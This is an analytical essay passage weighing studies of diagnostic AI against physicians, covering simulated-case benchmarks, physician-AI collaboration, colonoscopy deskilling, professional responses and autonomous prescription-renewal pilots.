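Microsoft's researchers published their results in *Science* on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports scores on two sets of simulated cases, 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. MAI-DxO got 83% of the complex cases right, while physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

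In a 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO scored up to 85.5%, while 21 physicians, who couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues, averaged 20%. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that these are core resources of modern medicine. Letting physicians look things up addressed part of that objection, and their score of 36% closed about a quarter of the gap. The JAMA essay, published two months before the *Science* paper, cites the older comparison, in which the AI was right about four times as often as physicians. The AI was right 2.3 times as often when physicians could use references.

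The physicians still worked alone, and they were generalists. In practice, a generalist would refer many of the complex cases to a specialist or a team, but the study included no specialists. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work and came from hospital records, whereas the complex cases were published reports, some of which the AI models might have seen in training.

The results will probably improve further. MAI-DxO did best with two of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its progress came from better underlying models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. This supports the complaint by Emanuel and his co-authors that published studies mostly test outdated AI. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI for the same reason, since 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they also rely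 on Goh's trial of GPT-4, another outdated model, to show that physicians worsen AI's performance.

### Getting the story from the patient

MAI-DxO asked its questions of a simulation. A patient might forget a symptom, describe it badly or not realize that it matters.

The essay's main evidence that AI can interview people comes from Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which took part in 159 text consultations with actors playing patients. Expert physicians rated AMIE favorably in 97% of consultations for drawing out the patient's complaint and in 85% for taking the medical history, compared with 50% for human physicians on both. AMIE also chose an appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, while primary care physicians did so in 37%.

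In a 2026 Oxford study, however, members of the public used a chatbot to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario, and the AI diagnosed much less accurately than when it received the same scenario as a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study" in a reply that Robert Wachter, a physician and author of a book on medical AI, published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which a real patient presumably wouldn't do.

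That criticism is fair, but it also applies to AMIE, whose actors were describing illnesses they didn't have. Actors who have prepared a role may report symptoms more clearly than the Oxford participants or real patients do.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler have better evidence in a study of 461 real visits at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician who could view the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made her own. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that 77.1% of the AI's recommendations were optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'. This shows that an AI can gather enough information from real patients to give good advice, at least in online care. It is weaker evidence that physicians make AI advice worse, because they may not have read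 the AI's recommendations.

The table lists these comparisons and one more from the essay, in which OpenAI's o3 model and 20 internists diagnosed complex cases. The internists saw only 302 of the 377 cases.

| System and task | Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, treatment | 159 consultations with actors | 90% | 37% |
| MAI-DxO, diagnosis | 304 complex cases, simulated | 83% | 36% |
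| o3, diagnosis | 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9% |
| MAI-DxO, diagnosis | Emergency cases, simulated | 80% | 47% |
| o1-preview, diagnosis at triage | 76 emergency patients' records | 67.1% | 55.3% |
| Cedars-Sinai's AI, treatment | 461 real visits | 77.1% | 67.1% |

AI did better in every row, but its lead was 33 to 53 points in the first four rows and 10 to 12 in the last two, which are closest to ordinary care. The studies used different tasks and models, so the difference could be a coincidence. It could also mean that AI is especially good at rare diseases and tidy cases.

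A commenter on Prasad's essay argues at length for the second explanation. In nearly every study where a model beats physicians, the commenter says, a human expert had already assembled and checked the case. Real records contain mistakes that doctors have copied from note to note for years. The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers. In another study, of 2,400 real patients, models did far worse when they had to gather the information themselves.

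MAI-DxO's result on emergency cases suggests that newer systems are much better at asking for information, but nobody has tested them as thoroughly on records that contain errors. A physician may not notice those errors either, but she can ask the patient or repeat the test.

### When a doctor's corrections do more harm than good

The second premise rests mainly on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by a similar amount.

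These averages combine very different experiments. Most of the experiments gave a person the AI's answer to a question the person was also answering, so the averages show what usually happens with that arrangement but not that every arrangement must fail.

The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, which is slightly different from doing worse. If the two are equally accurate, keeping a physician takes more time and money but doesn't harm patients. In the diagnostic trials with GPT-4, physicians with ordinary access scored far below the AI, but those using Everett's rebuilt version came close to it.

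The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 45 studies with mixed results. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, though not in every study. Explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI, including when its advice is wrong. LLMs modestly improve doctors' accuracy on average, which is a reason to give one to a doctor who would otherwise work without it, but isn't enough to decide whether a doctor should be involved at all.

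In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), an interview, Emanuel gives an arithmetical reason for the premise. The better the AI is, the fewer mistakes a doctor can find and the more correct answers she can wrongly overrule. This follows from the break-even rule. Suppose a doctor fixes 80% of an AI's errors. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, she improves on it as long as she overrules fewer than about 9% of its correct answers. If it is right in 99%, the limit falls to 0.8%. At the 99.9% that Emanuel uses as an example, it is less than one in 1,000.

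The systems in the table were right in 60% to 90% of cases, which leaves more errors for a good reviewer to correct. But fixing 80% of them is a generous assumption, because a physician who solves 36% of the complex cases alone is unlikely to fix most of the ones MAI-DxO gets wrong.

The calculation also counts all errors equally. If a doctor orders ten needless blood tests and stops one fatal prescription, she has added more errors than she removed, but most patients would still want her there. A hospital could ask her to step in only when the AI's plan is dangerous or when she has information the AI lacks, such as how sick the patient looks. Nobody has measured whether doctors could follow this rule.

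Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the harm partly to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among experts. But in the experiments where the AI gave wrong advice, many doctors gave up correct answers when it contradicted them, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. Doctors who always deferred to a more accurate AI would match its accuracy.

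Poor design may be another reason. According to the essay, researchers often tested AI "straight out of the box", without prompts suited to the task, which made it look worse than it is. The doctors in Goh's trial were at a similar disadvantage, because they got an ordinary chatbot and little training. If AI should be tested with better prompts, doctors using AI should be tested with better tools and training. Everett's results suggest that this can make a large difference, but they don't show that it is enough to beat the AI alone. The only LLM study described so far in which people did so involved medical students.

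The essay uses chess as an example of where this could lead. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and according to the essay, the best teams of humans and computers stayed ahead of computers alone until some time before 2017. If medicine followed the same path, AI could outperform doctors for years while good doctors working with AI still did better than AI alone. The comparison is imperfect because a chess program has the full position, while a medical AI depends on someone to notice and record the facts. Doctors may still be useful in that role long after their judgment about the diagnosis has stopped being useful.

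### Colonoscopies without AI

The evidence for deskilling comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to point out growths on the screen. The doctors were experienced and still did some colonoscopies without AI. The study analyzed only examinations of real patients done without AI.

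In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The doctors' detection rate with AI in the second period was only about 25%, lower than their rate without AI in the first. Since these tools usually help doctors find more adenomas, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

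Even if the AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors might instead have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something and paid less attention when it was off. That would be just as bad for the patients, but it might go away after a few weeks without the AI. To tell lost skill from reduced attention, researchers would have to take the AI away for longer and see whether detection recovered.

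AI can also teach clinicians. The Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult wrote better first drafts as the months passed, perhaps because they got feedback from it on what was wrong with their work. The colonoscopy software, by contrast, mostly shows doctors where to look.

Hospital leaders disagree about how much to worry. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health says that clinicians are already uncomfortable working without the AI. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, recalls similar fears that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Over time, he says, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. His example is reassuring only if medical AI becomes as dependable as that technology.

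The third premise is the least important to the argument, because if AI keeps improving, the gap would widen even if physicians kept all their skills. It also creates a problem for the proposal. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. A doctor who no longer makes diagnoses will probably lose the ability faster than one who checks an AI's diagnoses, so hospitals that adopted the proposal would need another way to maintain some doctors' skills.

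### Replies from physicians

The AMA published a framework on doctors' role in the same week as the essay. It makes physicians responsible for weighing evidence and competing risks and for fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." On LinkedIn he wrote that Emanuel might be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks". The American College of Physicians likewise wants AI to complement doctors' decision-making, not replace it.

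These are mostly claims about who should decide, so evidence about accuracy can't refute them, but it can make them harder to defend. If AI alone made fewer fatal mistakes, the AMA would have to say how many extra deaths it would accept to keep a physician involved. The AMA represents the physicians whose work is at stake, so it has an interest in the answer, as the Khoslas do.

The AMA's position is stronger for decisions that depend on a patient's wishes and circumstances, such as the plan for the lung lump in Goh's management trial. An AI can ask about these, but the studies in the table provide little evidence of how well it would handle the answers.

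Wachter accepts more of the essay than the AMA does. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given well-prepared facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. He also expects AI to learn to extract those facts from a messy case. But he objects that doctors do much else for patients, and he compares them to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out too late that he also did other useful things. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That figure shows the room for improvement, but not how many of those patients an AI would have diagnosed correctly.

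Prasad suggests that both sides could be right. Patients will always need human comfort, he says, but it doesn't have to come from a specialist. A home visit from an oncology nurse with a good bedside manner and an AI might be better than an appointment with an oncologist in a cold office. A person would still care for the patient but wouldn't compete with the AI over the diagnosis.

Eric Topol objects that the studies weren't done in real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". The Cedars-Sinai visits and a 2023 trial that the essay cites are exceptions. In the trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients under ordinary care took more than 56. The trial had only 32 patients, and adjusting a known drug for a known disease is much narrower than practicing medicine. But the time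 to reach the best dose is a closer measure of patients' health than a score on a vignette.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, raises the related objection that most of the studies measure processes, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and that hospitals have learned over decades that improving a process doesn't always help patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, where AI Consult improved the notes but had no clear effect on treatment failure. That trial tested clinicians with AI, so it is no more evidence against AI alone than against the arrangement the AMA prefers. Supporters of either arrangement would need to show that it improves patient outcomes.

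### Programs that already run without a doctor

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Physicians were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI could approve renewals in that class without a physician. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and leaves out riskier ones such as opioid painkillers.

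A renewal is a cautious place to start because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The AI mainly has to notice when something has changed. But its mistakes may be hard to find if a patient who should have stopped a drug keeps taking it. Checking 250 renewals would reveal a common error but could easily miss a rare one. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 500, the first 250 would have about a 60% chance of containing none.

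After those first checks, people supervise the system but no longer approve each decision, as with Vara's mammography software. This prevents doctors from overruling good advice, but it also means nobody can stop an individual mistake.

Regulators are only beginning to consider a broader role for AI. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on evaluating generative AI devices in roughly the way medicine evaluates physicians. Emanuel says regulation, liability and payment all have to change before autonomous AI can spread. He says these obstacles also prevent researchers from testing it on real patients, which is why so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

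Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess that would avoid part of this problem. Patients would talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians who had evaluated the same patients independently. This would test the first premise on real patients without putting the AI in charge of their care. Testing the second would require another group of physicians who could see MAI-DxO's assessment before deciding. To answer Ranji, the researchers would also have to follow the patients to find out who got better.
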